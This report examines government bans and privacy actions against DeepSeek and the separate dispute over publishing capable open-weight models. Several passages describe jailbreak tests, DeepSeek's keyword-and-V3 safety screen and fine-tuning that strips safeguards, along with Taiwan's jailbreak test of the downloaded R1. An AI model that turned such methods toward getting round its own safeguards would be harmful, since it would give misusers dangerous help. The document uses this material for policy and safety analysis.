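# Bans on Chinese AI models and the case against releasing capable open weights

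## The app, the online service and the downloadable weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, makes large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In January 2025 it released a chatbot that rivalled the best American ones, and governments began to restrict it almost at once. Italy's data protection authority barred the company from processing Italians' data. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists Taiwan, Australia, South Korea and Canada among the governments that kept DeepSeek off official devices. Most objections concerned where users' data went and who could give the company orders.

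DeepSeek had also published the model's weights for anyone to download, but few of the restrictions concerned them. Whether companies should publish capable models is a separate dispute that involves American developers as much as Chinese ones. A government can decide whether to restrict DeepSeek's app and online service without resolving that dispute.

### What DeepSeek released in January 2025

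On 15 January DeepSeek (2025) announced a free phone app for Apple and Android devices that used its V3 model. The app sends whatever the user types to DeepSeek's computers, which run the model and send back the answer. On 20 January the company released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and which DeepSeek (2025) presented as the equal of OpenAI's o1.

From that day, people could use R1 on DeepSeek's website. Developers could also call it from their own programs through an application programming interface (API), paying $0.55 per million tokens (fragments of words) of new input and $2.19 per million tokens of output. Anyone could also download R1's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and those of six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation.

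The downloads came under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the material. DeepSeek had previously written its own licence terms. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek AI assistant surpasses ChatGPT on US App Store* (2025), it dropped them because developers had to spend effort working out what non-standard terms meant.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, according to the company's own notice and the file history on its page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Accounts of these weeks often treat the release and the stock market shock that followed as one event. Christakis and Raj, for example, date the release to Monday 27 January. On that day, the app stood above ChatGPT at the top of Apple's list of free apps, and investors became alarmed. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell about 17%, cutting the company's market value by nearly $589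 billion.

The week's difference matters because public alarm followed the app's success. By the time Italy acted on 30 January, the weights had been on the open internet for ten days, so no order about an app could have kept anyone from getting them.

### What weights are, and what self-hosting changes

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. R1 has 671 billion of them. At one byte each, the format DeepSeek used, they take up nearly 700 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard disk, but running the model takes far more computing power than a phone has. So the phone app never contained the model, and deleting the app removes only one way of using the model.

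The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than a hundred experts, places models on a scale of access. Models at one end can't be used by anyone outside the company. Hosted services are next, which people use through the maker's app, website or API, and open-weight models such as R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are further along. DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", but the report uses that term only for releases that also include the training data and code, so "open-weight" is more accurate.

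Self-hosting means downloading the weights and running them on one's own machines or a provider's. The user's text then goes to whoever operates those machines, and none of it has to reach DeepSeek. A product's branding doesn't reliably show where the text goes. A product with another name may send its users' text to DeepSeek through the API, and a chatbot that advertises R1 may run the model on servers in Frankfurt without sending DeepSeek any text.

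Self-hosted copies also lack a layer of protection that the online service has. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on the model, describes how the service screens conversations. Software checks each user's message against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to V3 along with eleven written safety standards, and the service uses V3's verdict to decide whether to withdraw the answer.

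The researchers then compared R1 with and without this screen on 1,120 questions about crime, self-harm, discrimination and similar subjects, using an OpenAI model to judge the answers. On the plain questions, the bare model gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and the screened service 8.5%. When the researchers added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse, the unsafe rate rose to 85.9% for the bare model and fell to 4.3% for the screened service.

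The second figure makes the service look slightly better than it is, because the service achieved it by refusing 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts outright. The test also counted bad answers of every sort, from prejudice to bomb-making, so it doesn't measure help with serious weapons. Still, the gap is very large, which is awkward for the bans. By DeepSeek's own numbers, the hosted version that governments removed from their phones is much harder to misuse than the downloadable version, which they did not restrict.

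Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a company can open a closed model whenever it likes, but it cannot close one that other people have already copied. DeepSeek's app would stop working immediately if the company switched off its servers, but copies of R1 on other people's disks would still work even if DeepSeek deleted its own files.

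Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as a significant barrier to casual misusers. A determined person will still find a copy elsewhere. Fixes are also limited because they reach only the users who choose to install them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned, or further trained, thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

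### Three objections

The data objection is that users' data goes to a place, or falls under a law, that does not protect it. The 14 February version of DeepSeek's own *Privacy Policy* (2025) stated that the company stored the data it collected on servers in China and might share it with law enforcement and public authorities where it believed in good faith that this was necessary. DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026) contains both statements.

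Sources disagree about whether the privacy policy in force at launch specified where the data went. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, writes that it did not. But the technology site BGR quoted a sentence about servers in China from DeepSeek's privacy page in January 2025, so at least one version that month did.

The foreign-control objection is that a foreign state can direct the maker, or has already shaped the product. Beijing might order DeepSeek to hand over chat logs or change the app's answers, but it has no such control over a copy running on someone else's machine, such as a server in Ottawa. That copy would still contain whatever training put into the weights. Christakis cites tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, in which DeepSeek models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives even when the testers ran the weights locally.

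The capability objection is that publishing weights gives dangerous abilities to anyone, no matter who made the model. The main concern is that models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. DeepSeek's own researchers conceded much of this objection. Guo and colleagues warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that its better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that further fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections.

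Tse and colleagues list the same problems and add that the developer cannot see who is using the model or for what. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, developed their framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights, so their version of the objection would be hard to read as a disguised complaint about China.

The capability objection applies only if the model is good enough to matter and its release adds to what criminals could already do with existing tools. That added harm, called the marginal risk, is difficult to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that a series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little.

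### One model in four situations

To separate the objections, the table applies each one to R1 when run by different operators, and then to an American model of the same ability. A "device ban" here means an order to public bodies to keep a product off government systems and devices; the public can still use it.

| Situation | Data objection | Foreign-control objection | Capability objection | Would a device ban help? |
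|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DeepSeek app on an official's phone | Applies: the text goes to servers in China | Applies: the maker answers to Chinese law and can change the service at any time | Barely applies: the official is not the likely misuser, and the screen is in place | Yes |
| The same weights on an agency's own server | Falls away, if the agency secures the server | Applies in part: nobody in China runs this copy, but the effects of training remain | Barely applies to this copy | Only if the ban covers the model as well as the app |
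| The same weights in a criminal's hands | Does not apply | Hardly applies | Applies in full | No |
| An equally able American open-weight model | Does not apply when self-hosted | No Chinese control, though other governments may worry about Washington | Applies just as much | No |

The ban works as intended on the official's phone, but its effect on the agency's server is less clear. Scimex's *Australian federal government bans Chinese AI DeepSeek on devices* (2025) collected expert comments in the week of the Australian ban. Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher at the University of Adelaide, noted that some governments had banned the app but none had banned the model. Suranga Seneviratne of the University of Sydney added that a complete ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can host a copy.

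Some later measures reach further. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe a US Department of Homeland Security order of October 2026 that restricts both DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. They find it unclear how the order treats models that other developers fine-tuned from DeepSeek's models or trained on those models' outputs.

Even an order that covers the weights governs only what public bodies buy and run, so it does not reach a criminal using his own device. He may never have opened the DeepSeek app either, and he has good reason to avoid it, since no company screens or logs the use of a self-hosted copy. The largest models require expensive hardware and some skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from them to lie mostly with well-resourced actors. These requirements limit how many people can exploit the full R1, but they do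 not affect whether a device ban stops those who can.

The American model in the table has a real counterpart. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, it tested gpt-oss-120b on the hands-on knowledge that laboratory biology requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model and that a revised R1 performed comparably.

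American open-weight models match DeepSeek's less closely on general ability. Willison (2025) quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis as placing gpt-oss-120b behind the revised R1. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that in 2026 the same firm ranked Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra first among American open-weight models but below DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro.

None of this proves that either R1 or gpt-oss-120b was dangerous. OpenAI reported that even versions of gpt-oss-120b it had fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. But if the two models are about equally capable, the objection to releasing capable weights applies about equally to both, and a rule based only on who made the model will treat them differently for reasons unrelated to misuse.

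Some countries neither make frontier models, the most advanced ones, nor host the companies that do. Such a country can remove an app from its ministries, but it has no developer of its own to restrain and cannot by itself stop someone abroad from using published weights to attack its banks or hospitals. It therefore depends on decisions that others make before the weights are released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

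## Privacy regulators and the case about data held in China

Christakis and Raj report that Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek's service collected users' prompts, chat histories and uploaded files, along with device, network and location data, and stored it all in China. Users also put other people's details into prompts, and the Dutch privacy regulator warned that this could send information about those people to China without their knowledge or consent.

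Users can do little about their data once it is in China. Euroconsumers (2025), a European consumer group, argued that Chinese law makes companies give state authorities unrestricted access to personal data, with no guarantee that the authorities will be open about it or take only what they need. DeepSeek also had no representative in the EU for more than four months, so users who wanted their chats deleted had nobody in Europe to ask. Luxembourg's regulator said this made privacy rights "difficult, if not impossible" to exercise.

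The argument is that users have no way to find out whether Chinese officials have read their chats, and no effective remedy if they have. It does not require proof that officials have read any. DeepSeek's own security was also a concern. Christakis reports that in January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of chat histories and secret keys.

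### Italy's order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January 2025 it wrote to Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek, the two companies that run the chatbot. Its main questions, listed in the press release *IA* (Garante Privacy, 2025), were what personal data the companies collected, from what sources, why and on what legal basis, and whether they kept it on servers in China. It also asked how they trained the model and whether they had scraped personal data from the web. The companies had 20 days to answer, according to Security Affairs' *Italy’s data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*.

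The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores. They also claimed that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did not apply to them. The Garante judged the reply "totally insufficient" and issued its order on 30 January.

The text of that order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025), deals with the companies' legal claim first. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers services to people inside it. The Garante checked and found that the app had indeed gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. DeepSeek was therefore serving people in Italy, whatever its plans, and had to follow the law. The Garante then found these breaches:

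| Duty under the GDPR | What the Garante found |
|---|---|
| Cooperate with the regulator (Article 31) | The reply did not clarify the main points about how the companies used data |
| Inform users properly (Articles 12–14) | The privacy policy was incomplete and only in English |
| Have a legal basis for each use of data (Article 6) | The policy did not give one for each use |
| Respect people's rights over their data (Chapter III) | The missing information made those rights harder to exercise |
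| Keep data secure (Article 32) | The companies stored the data in China |
| Appoint an EU representative (Article 27) | The companies had not appointed one |

Only one of the Garante's findings, the one on security, is about China. The Garante gave it a single sentence and did not explain why storing data there was insecure. Romano, a legal scholar, reads the decision as a response to DeepSeek's opacity about how it uses data, which fits the findings as a whole.

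The Garante learned from DeepSeek's privacy policy that the company stored data in China, and Euroconsumers found the same statement there in January 2025. Christakis is therefore probably wrong that the launch version of the policy didn't mention it.

The Garante's order bars the two companies from processing the personal data of people in Italy through the DeepSeek service, under threat of fines and criminal penalties. The Garante announced it in *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante Privacy, 2025) as a move to block DeepSeek, and news outlets such as Insurance Journal wrote that Italy had blocked the app, but the order is narrower. It does not ban the app from devices, require ministries to remove anything, prohibit Italians from using the chatbot, or cover the weights.

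The Garante's ban still appears to be in force. The regulator called the limitation "definitive", though it reserved further decisions until it had finished investigating. Christakis and Raj found the ban still in place in January 2026. The regulator's July 2026 summary of its annual report, *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2026), lists the decision and does not mention lifting it.

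Italians could still reach the service more than ten months after the Garante's order. On 10 December 2025, officials from Italy's competition and consumer authority asked the chatbot in Italian how it was, and it replied (AGCM, 2025). The authority had opened its own case because it thought DeepSeek's warning to users that the chatbot could make things up was too vague.

Six days later AGCM closed the case without finding an infringement and made binding DeepSeek's promises to show permanent warnings in Italian, and Italian terms of use to anyone with an Italian internet address. This would be the first time DeepSeek had adapted its site for a single country. AGCM thus accepted improvements to a service for Italians after the Garante had forbidden DeepSeek to process Italians' data at all. DeepSeek had voluntarily withdrawn its app from Italian app stores before the Garante issued its order.

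### South Korea's settlement

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission made more progress by negotiating. DeepSeek launched there on 15 January 2025 without a local representative and with a privacy policy only in Chinese and English. The commission emailed questions to the company on 31 January. According to Christakis and Raj, DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account when it launched worldwide. On 15 February, DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean stores on the commission's advice, but existing users could keep using it. Several ministries had separately blocked DeepSeek on their own systems.

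The commission then found that DeepSeek had been sending the full content of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company owned by ByteDance, the creator of TikTok. DeepSeek had sent personal data to several firms in China and the United States without telling users or asking their permission. It said it used Volcano Engine for cloud services, security and improvements to the interface, but the commission considered it unnecessary to send whole prompts for those purposes.

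DeepSeek also failed to check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 14, and it gave users no way to keep their prompts out of training. Its privacy policy allowed it to collect "keystroke patterns and rhythms", a phrase that alarmed officials in several countries. DeepSeek told the commission that its staff had drafted that line before deciding what the app would collect, and that it had never collected such data.

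DeepSeek fixed much of this during the inspection. It added a training opt-out on 17 March and supplied a Korean privacy policy on 28 March. It also introduced an age check, and it stopped sending new prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April. On 24 April the commission published its findings and told the company to delete what it had already transferred. The app returned on 28 April, about ten weeks after its withdrawal. The recommendations became binding, and the commission planned to inspect DeepSeek at least twice a year.

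The app returned even though DeepSeek continued to store users' data in China. The Korean commission had objected mainly to undisclosed data sharing and a lack of choice for users, and DeepSeek could fix these problems without moving its servers. After the settlement, the Chinese authorities could still demand whatever data remained.

Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek cooperated because the Korean commission had more leverage, having ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data in an earlier case. DeepSeek may also have cared more about the Korean market than about any single European one. These are guesses about motive, and they acknowledge a more innocent explanation, that DeepSeek was facing a dozen regulators at once with reportedly fewer than 200 employees.

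The kind of demand may matter too. On 21 May 2025 the Greek regulator ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, and a week later the company told the regulator it had appointed a firm in Vienna. This was a small, specific task that DeepSeek could complete without changing how its service worked.

### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop transferring data to China, or make the transfers comply with the GDPR. DeepSeek did none of these.

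On 27 June the commissioner turned to Apple and Google instead, reporting DeepSeek to them as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 of that law lets anyone notify a platform of content they believe to be illegal, and the platform must then review the notice and decide what to do. Regulators in three other German states had coordinated with Berlin. The notices were not binding, both companies declined to act on them, and the app stayed in their German stores.

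People normally use such notices for content that is plainly illegal. Christakis and Raj point out that in this case Apple and Google would have had to act almost as judges in a complicated privacy dispute. Conflicting notices from regulators in different countries might also have left the same app available in only some EU states.

### Whether the data was "transferred"

The commissioner's case relied on Chapter V of the GDPR, which governs transfers of personal data out of the EU. A company can transfer data freely if the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a ruling that the destination country protects data well enough. Otherwise the company generally needs safeguards, such as contracts that bind the recipient. China has no adequacy decision, and the commissioner saw no convincing evidence that DeepSeek gave the data equivalent protection. Euroconsumers had made much the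 same argument in January.

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks this is the wrong part of the law. Under the GDPR, a transfer requires one organisation to pass data to another outside the EU. When someone in Berlin types a question into DeepSeek's app, the user gives the text directly to DeepSeek in China, and no European organisation passes it on. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an almost identical example in its guidelines and concludes that Chapter V "does not apply".

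Christakis's criticism may not defeat the whole Berlin case. Chapter V could still matter if DeepSeek collected the data and then passed it to a separate company, as it did when it sent Korean users' prompts to Volcano Engine. The commissioner referred to "Chinese data processors", and Christakis leaves open that some transfers take place. But that argument would apply only to the onward sharing, and sending data directly from a user's phone to China would still not count as a transfer.

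Even if Christakis is right, DeepSeek must still have a legal basis for using the data and limit that use to stated purposes. It must also tell users what it does with their data, respect their rights, keep the data secure and have an EU representative. The Garante relied on most of these duties and never cited Chapter V, which is why Christakis and Raj consider its order more precise.

How much China matters depends on the legal argument. China has no adequacy decision, so under Chapter V the company needs another legal basis for transferring data there. Under the duty to keep data secure, a regulator has to assess what risk storage in China creates and whether DeepSeek has done enough about it. A regulator could make a serious case from Chinese law on state access, but the Garante did not spell one out.

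### How far the cases were about China

The Garante's treatment of OpenAI suggests that it was not simply hostile to Chinese companies. In March 2023 it temporarily blocked ChatGPT, objecting that OpenAI told users too little, had no valid legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages properly. It lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI made changes. In December 2024 it fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI appealed.

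Italy's data protection authority has continued to act against American firms since the DeepSeek order. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI, an American service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the company's failings included an inadequate privacy notice and a delay in appointing an EU representative, both of which were also issues in the DeepSeek case. In November 2026 the authority fined Meta about 0.47% of its worldwide revenue, according to Teraz.sk's *Taliansky úrad na ochranu údajov udelil firme Meta pokutu 805 miliónov* (2026).

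The ChatGPT ban ended in weeks, while the DeepSeek ban has lasted nearly two years. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference largely to the companies' behaviour, since OpenAI cooperated and DeepSeek denied that the law applied. That is plausible, but OpenAI also had an easier task. It could satisfy the Garante with better notices and new settings, whereas DeepSeek would probably also have to address its storage of data in China.

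Regulators elsewhere also worried explicitly about Chinese state access. The Berlin commissioner stressed that Chinese authorities had extensive rights to data, and Poland's regulator mentioned servers in China when it urged "extreme caution". The regulator in the German state of Hesse was more neutral, advising care with AI providers based outside the EU or in any country without an adequacy decision, and did not name DeepSeek. Such advice still treats countries differently, but according to how well they protect data.

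DeepSeek's Chinese origin made the case more serious for several regulators. But most of the specific failings they identified would have been illegal for a company from any country, and the Korean commission objected to undisclosed data sharing with American firms as well as Chinese ones.

### The limits of privacy law

These regulators have power over personal data. A hospital in Turin that runs R1 on its own server falls outside the Garante's order, but it becomes responsible for protecting its patients' data and for any security weaknesses in the model. A criminal who uses the same weights to write malware may not process anyone's personal data. Neither the Garante's findings nor the complaints from Berlin and Seoul concerned what the model could help such a person do.

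Privacy law can apply to a model because of the data used to train it. The Garante's questions about web scraping suggested this approach, and the Korean commission had earlier ordered models destroyed. But such a case depends on whether the developer obtained the data lawfully, which doesn't determine whether the model is dangerous.

Luxembourg's regulator came closest to addressing the weights when it recommended against installing the model's files on computer systems. This was only advice, and the regulator's stated concerns were about privacy.

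### What happened to DeepSeek's use

Downloads of DeepSeek's model weights from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The downloadable models were thus spreading quickly while privacy regulators concentrated on the hosted service. Christakis and Raj take the rise as a sign that regulation had no discernible effect on the company's global growth. But no privacy regulator had restricted these downloads, and the figure doesn't measure how many people used the app, so it cannot show that the orders failed.

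Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share are more relevant to the chatbot. Microsoft estimated the share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia and between 11% and 18% in several African countries. It remained low in North America and Europe. Christakis and Raj attribute the low Western share partly to regulation and partly to government device bans and companies' own restrictions.

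That may be right, but the figures do not separate regulation from other causes. Westerners already had ChatGPT and its rivals, while American services face restrictions in Belarus, Cuba and Russia. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and seems to come preinstalled on Chinese phones in some regions. Microsoft also sells competing AI products, so it is not disinterested. A better test would compare Italy, where the app left the stores, with Germany, where it stayed, before and after January 2025. Christakis and Raj do not make that comparison.

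## Bans on government devices and intelligence warnings

While privacy regulators questioned DeepSeek about its service, security officials were removing it from government computers. The Garante had to identify duties that DeepSeek had breached, but a government can decide what its own staff install without showing that the company did anything wrong. Most of the government orders are short and give only a sentence or two of reasons. Those reasons, and each order's definition of what it covers, are the best evidence of which objection officials had in mind and whether they meant to restrict the weights.

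### Australia's Direction 001-2025

On 4 February 2025 Stephanie Foster, the secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, directed federal bodies to keep everything DeepSeek offers, including its apps and websites, off their computers and phones, and to remove anything already installed. She issued the direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the security rules for federal bodies. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists it as Direction 001-2025.

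According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, Foster's reasons were the large amount of data that DeepSeek collects and the risk that a foreign government could issue "extrajudicial directions" (orders made outside the courts) about that data, in breach of Australian law. These are the data objection and the foreign-control objection, though she applied the second to users' data, not the model's answers. Neither reason concerns what a criminal could do with a capable model.

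The direction binds what Australian law calls non-corporate Commonwealth entities. iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers* describes these as basically all federal departments and agencies, but not bodies such as the broadcaster ABC, the broadband company NBN Co or Australia Post. The public can still use DeepSeek. Andrew Charlton, the government's cybersecurity envoy, said the main risk came from exposing government systems to such applications.

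Agencies can get an exemption only if they need DeepSeek for national security or regulatory work, which includes law enforcement. Home Affairs made this rule stricter than the TikTok direction of April 2023, which let an agency's chief security officer approve any "legitimate business reason".

The TikTok direction was the first in a series. In July 2024 Home Affairs told agencies to look for signs of foreign ownership, control or influence whenever they bought or maintained technology, and to manage and report the risks. A direction on DeepSeek followed in February 2025, and one on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of security software, came 17 days later. In October 2025 Foster required agencies to remove everything on a central deny list from their systems by the end of the month. The only entries the department had made public were TikTok, DeepSeek and Kaspersky. Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs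 updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025) quotes her as citing threats of "foreign interference, espionage and sabotage" as grounds for that direction.

Officials had thus developed these directions to decide which suppliers to trust with government systems. A direction to departments about their own devices would be an unusual place to address the separate question of whether a published model helps criminals.

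Most state governments followed the federal government within days. iTnews' *Most Australian states and territories ban DeepSeek* reports that New South Wales had acted first and described its restriction as consistent with how it treated many new applications. Tasmania was still considering its position when the others moved. It later issued its own direction, and its Department of Premier and Cabinet told staff that advice from intelligence and security agencies had informed the decision.

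These bans add little independent evidence about the risk. The Queensland Government's *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* (2025), for example, closely follows the federal bans. Its restrictions list has three entries, TikTok, DeepSeek and Kaspersky, each with the number of the matching federal direction.

### Was the order "country-agnostic"?

Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, called the government's approach "country-agnostic", according to SBS's *Chinese AI app DeepSeek banned on all Australian government devices*. But the direction names only one company, a Chinese one. In the comments that Scimex collected, van den Hengel argued that governments had banned the app because it came from China and "not because of anything particular that it does". He thought the same of the TikTok ban.

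Kai Riemer, who studies information technology at the University of Sydney, agreed with Burke. In comments published by the University of Sydney (2025), he called the ban "just prudent data security" and said that government data should not be stored offshore in any country.

Riemer's principle is sensible, but it would also cover American chatbots that process data abroad, which Australian governments did not ban. The WA Government's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) states that the state's position does not extend to other AI products. The Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025) came closer to Riemer's principle by advising staff to keep personal and sensitive information out of every commercial AI tool, but it prohibited only DeepSeek.

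Burke's description fits the test in Foster's second reason better than it fits the result. The test is whether a foreign government can direct a company without going through the courts. Officials can apply it to a company from any country, and the Kaspersky ban suggests that they did not apply it only to Chinese ones. An American company that must obey an American court's warrant would probably pass, because a warrant is not extrajudicial. DeepSeek could fail even if it had never misused any data.

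This also leaves DeepSeek with no obvious way to satisfy the Australian government. It got its app back into South Korean stores by adding settings and stopping some data transfers, but no setting can put it beyond the reach of Chinese law.

### The exemption for models that agencies run themselves

Victoria and South Australia exempt some open-source models from their DeepSeek bans, which most accounts of the Australian ban leave out. Both states define DeepSeek products as everything that DeepSeek or its related companies supply "directly or indirectly", including websites and web services. Both then exclude open-source large language models if the entire codebase is available for inspection, the agency deploys the model locally on a government system, and "appropriate mitigations are in place". The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* and the ruling by the South Australian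 Government (2025) use the same wording for these provisions.

South Australian public servants may not open DeepSeek's website at work, but their agencies may download R1 and run it on their own servers. The state's ruling gives the same reasons as Foster: DeepSeek's data collection and its exposure to a foreign government. Running the model on a properly secured agency server removes most of both problems, so those reasons also support the exception.

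The exception shows that the two states saw the danger in the connection to DeepSeek rather than in the model itself. It is hard to reconcile with the capability objection, because anyone who thought R1's weights too dangerous to publish would be unlikely to let departments download them. It does not show that the states considered misuse and dismissed it, since a department running R1 for its own staff adds almost nothing to the danger from criminals.

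It is less clear whether the federal direction contains the same exception. Neither Home Affairs' public summary nor the notice announcing the order, the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Direction Update* (2025), mentions locally run models. But two states used the same paragraph while carrying out the federal direction, so they probably copied a federal definition, either from the direction or from guidance that came with it. Western Australia and Queensland mention no exception, but they also aligned their rules with the federal one, so any definition in it would probably apply there too.

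R1 may not meet the first condition if officials read it strictly, because DeepSeek did not publish everything it used in training, and nobody can inspect 671 billion parameters the way a programmer reads source code. The exception also does not clearly cover an agency that uses R1 through an Australian or American cloud company. That copy sends nothing to DeepSeek, but it does not run on a government system, and a cautious lawyer might say that DeepSeek supplied it "indirectly".

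Victoria set much tighter terms for staff who need DeepSeek's own service than for those using a local copy of the model. They must be doing law enforcement or regulatory work and must use a separate device with no access to classified information. They must also log in with a generic email address, enter only public information, and keep the device away from sensitive conversations. For a local copy, Victoria leaves the "appropriate mitigations" to each agency's judgment.

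### The Czech warning

The Czech Republic's cyber agency, NÚKIB, gave the fullest public reasoning in its 34-paragraph *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek*, dated 9 July 2025 and issued the next day. The agency rated the threat "High", meaning likely to very likely.

A warning of this kind requires operators of critical infrastructure and other important systems to include the threat in their risk assessments and respond to it, but it is not a ban. NÚKIB's *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 10. července 2025* (2025), the agency's guidance on the warning, confirms that the general public has no duty to act. The ban came from the Czech government, which passed a resolution on 9 July barring state bodies from using DeepSeek's products on any state-owned device and giving them 30 days to comply, according to the agency's announcement, NÚKIB (2025).

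NÚKIB first cites China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires every citizen and organisation to support intelligence work and keep it secret. Under rules from 2021, technology makers must also report security flaws to a Chinese ministry within two days and may not tell foreign organisations about them. The ministry passes the reports to the Ministry of State Security, so Chinese intelligence could learn of a flaw in DeepSeek's app while the app's foreign users remained unaware.

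Like Berlin's commissioner, NÚKIB found that DeepSeek stores users' text and device details in China. It also reports transfers to Huawei, China Mobile and ByteDance. It says the iPhone version sends some data unencrypted and elsewhere uses 3DES, an outdated cipher, with keys written into the app's code. The Android version has flaws that let other apps show fake login screens and steal passwords.

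NÚKIB concludes that China is "highly likely" to use DeepSeek's products for intelligence work, based on the law, the data flows and China's past conduct. That conduct includes a hacking campaign against the Czech foreign ministry by APT31, a group that Czech agencies link to China's Ministry of State Security. The agency gives no example of DeepSeek handing a user's chats to Chinese intelligence. It says it also relied on classified information, so outsiders can check only part of its case. The security flaws are a firmer basis for concern because independent researchers can test an app.

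Some of the other evidence is weak. To show that DeepSeek has deeper ties to the state, NÚKIB mentions that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium with China's premier, that its offices are in important technology districts, and that its parent company holds an official high-tech designation. Many successful Chinese technology companies would fit that description.

The Czech exemption is clearer than the Australian one. Both the warning and the government's resolution exempt DeepSeek's open-source language models if they are deployed locally and cannot communicate with DeepSeek's servers. The wording resembles the Australian states' text, including the list of "predecessor, successor, parent, subsidiary" companies. NÚKIB says it drew on information from foreign partners, and it may have borrowed wording from them too.

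The computer security team at Masaryk University in Brno, CSIRT-MU, pointed out in its *Warning* that even a local model can send requests over the internet unless an administrator blocks them. The software that runs the weights may connect to other machines. Installing a model on a laptop is therefore not necessarily enough to meet the Czech condition.

NÚKIB also discusses propaganda, citing the chatbot's refusal to talk about the Tiananmen Square killings and its answers on Taiwan, but it introduces this as a point "beyond the justification for this warning". This helps keep the exemption for local copies consistent, because bias from training stays in the weights wherever they run. If propaganda had been one of the formal grounds, NÚKIB would have struggled to explain why a local copy was acceptable.

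In its warning, the Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB describes hackers who attack DeepSeek users by intercepting their messages or stealing their passwords. It does not discuss hackers who use DeepSeek's models to attack others.

In September 2025 NÚKIB issued a second notice, *Warning* (2025), about the transfer of data to China. It covered more than DeepSeek, which suggests that the agency saw the company as one case of a general problem.

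### Taiwan's ban and its test of the downloaded model

Taiwan cited DeepSeek's Chinese origin more directly. At the end of January 2025, its Ministry of Digital Affairs told government departments not to use DeepSeek's AI service. The ministry said that the service "is a Chinese product" and that its operation involves cross-border transmission and leaks of information (Taipei Times, 2025). The ministry's *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* extended the warning to operators of critical infrastructure. On 3 February, Premier Cho Jung-tai said that the prohibition would cover all government agencies (Garcia, 2025, *All agencies prohibited from using DeepSeek*).

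Taiwan has an obvious reason to treat a model's Chinese origin as a risk in itself, since Beijing claims the island and threatens it militarily. Before the ban, Taiwan's cabinet had already forbidden officials to give confidential information to any generative AI.

In February the digital ministry said it would keep the ban but evaluate the model to understand what it could do, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan continues ban on DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). The National Institute of Cyber Security, a government-backed research body, then tested the downloadable version, which almost no other authority had done.

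The National Institute of Cyber Security's *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告* describes a test with 500 jailbreak prompts. The downloaded model resisted only 20% to 32% of the attacks that tried to get it to continue a piece of text. The institute concluded that the offline model carried a higher security risk than the online one because it seemed to come without added safeguards. It advised private companies not to adopt the model and research users to add their own protections.

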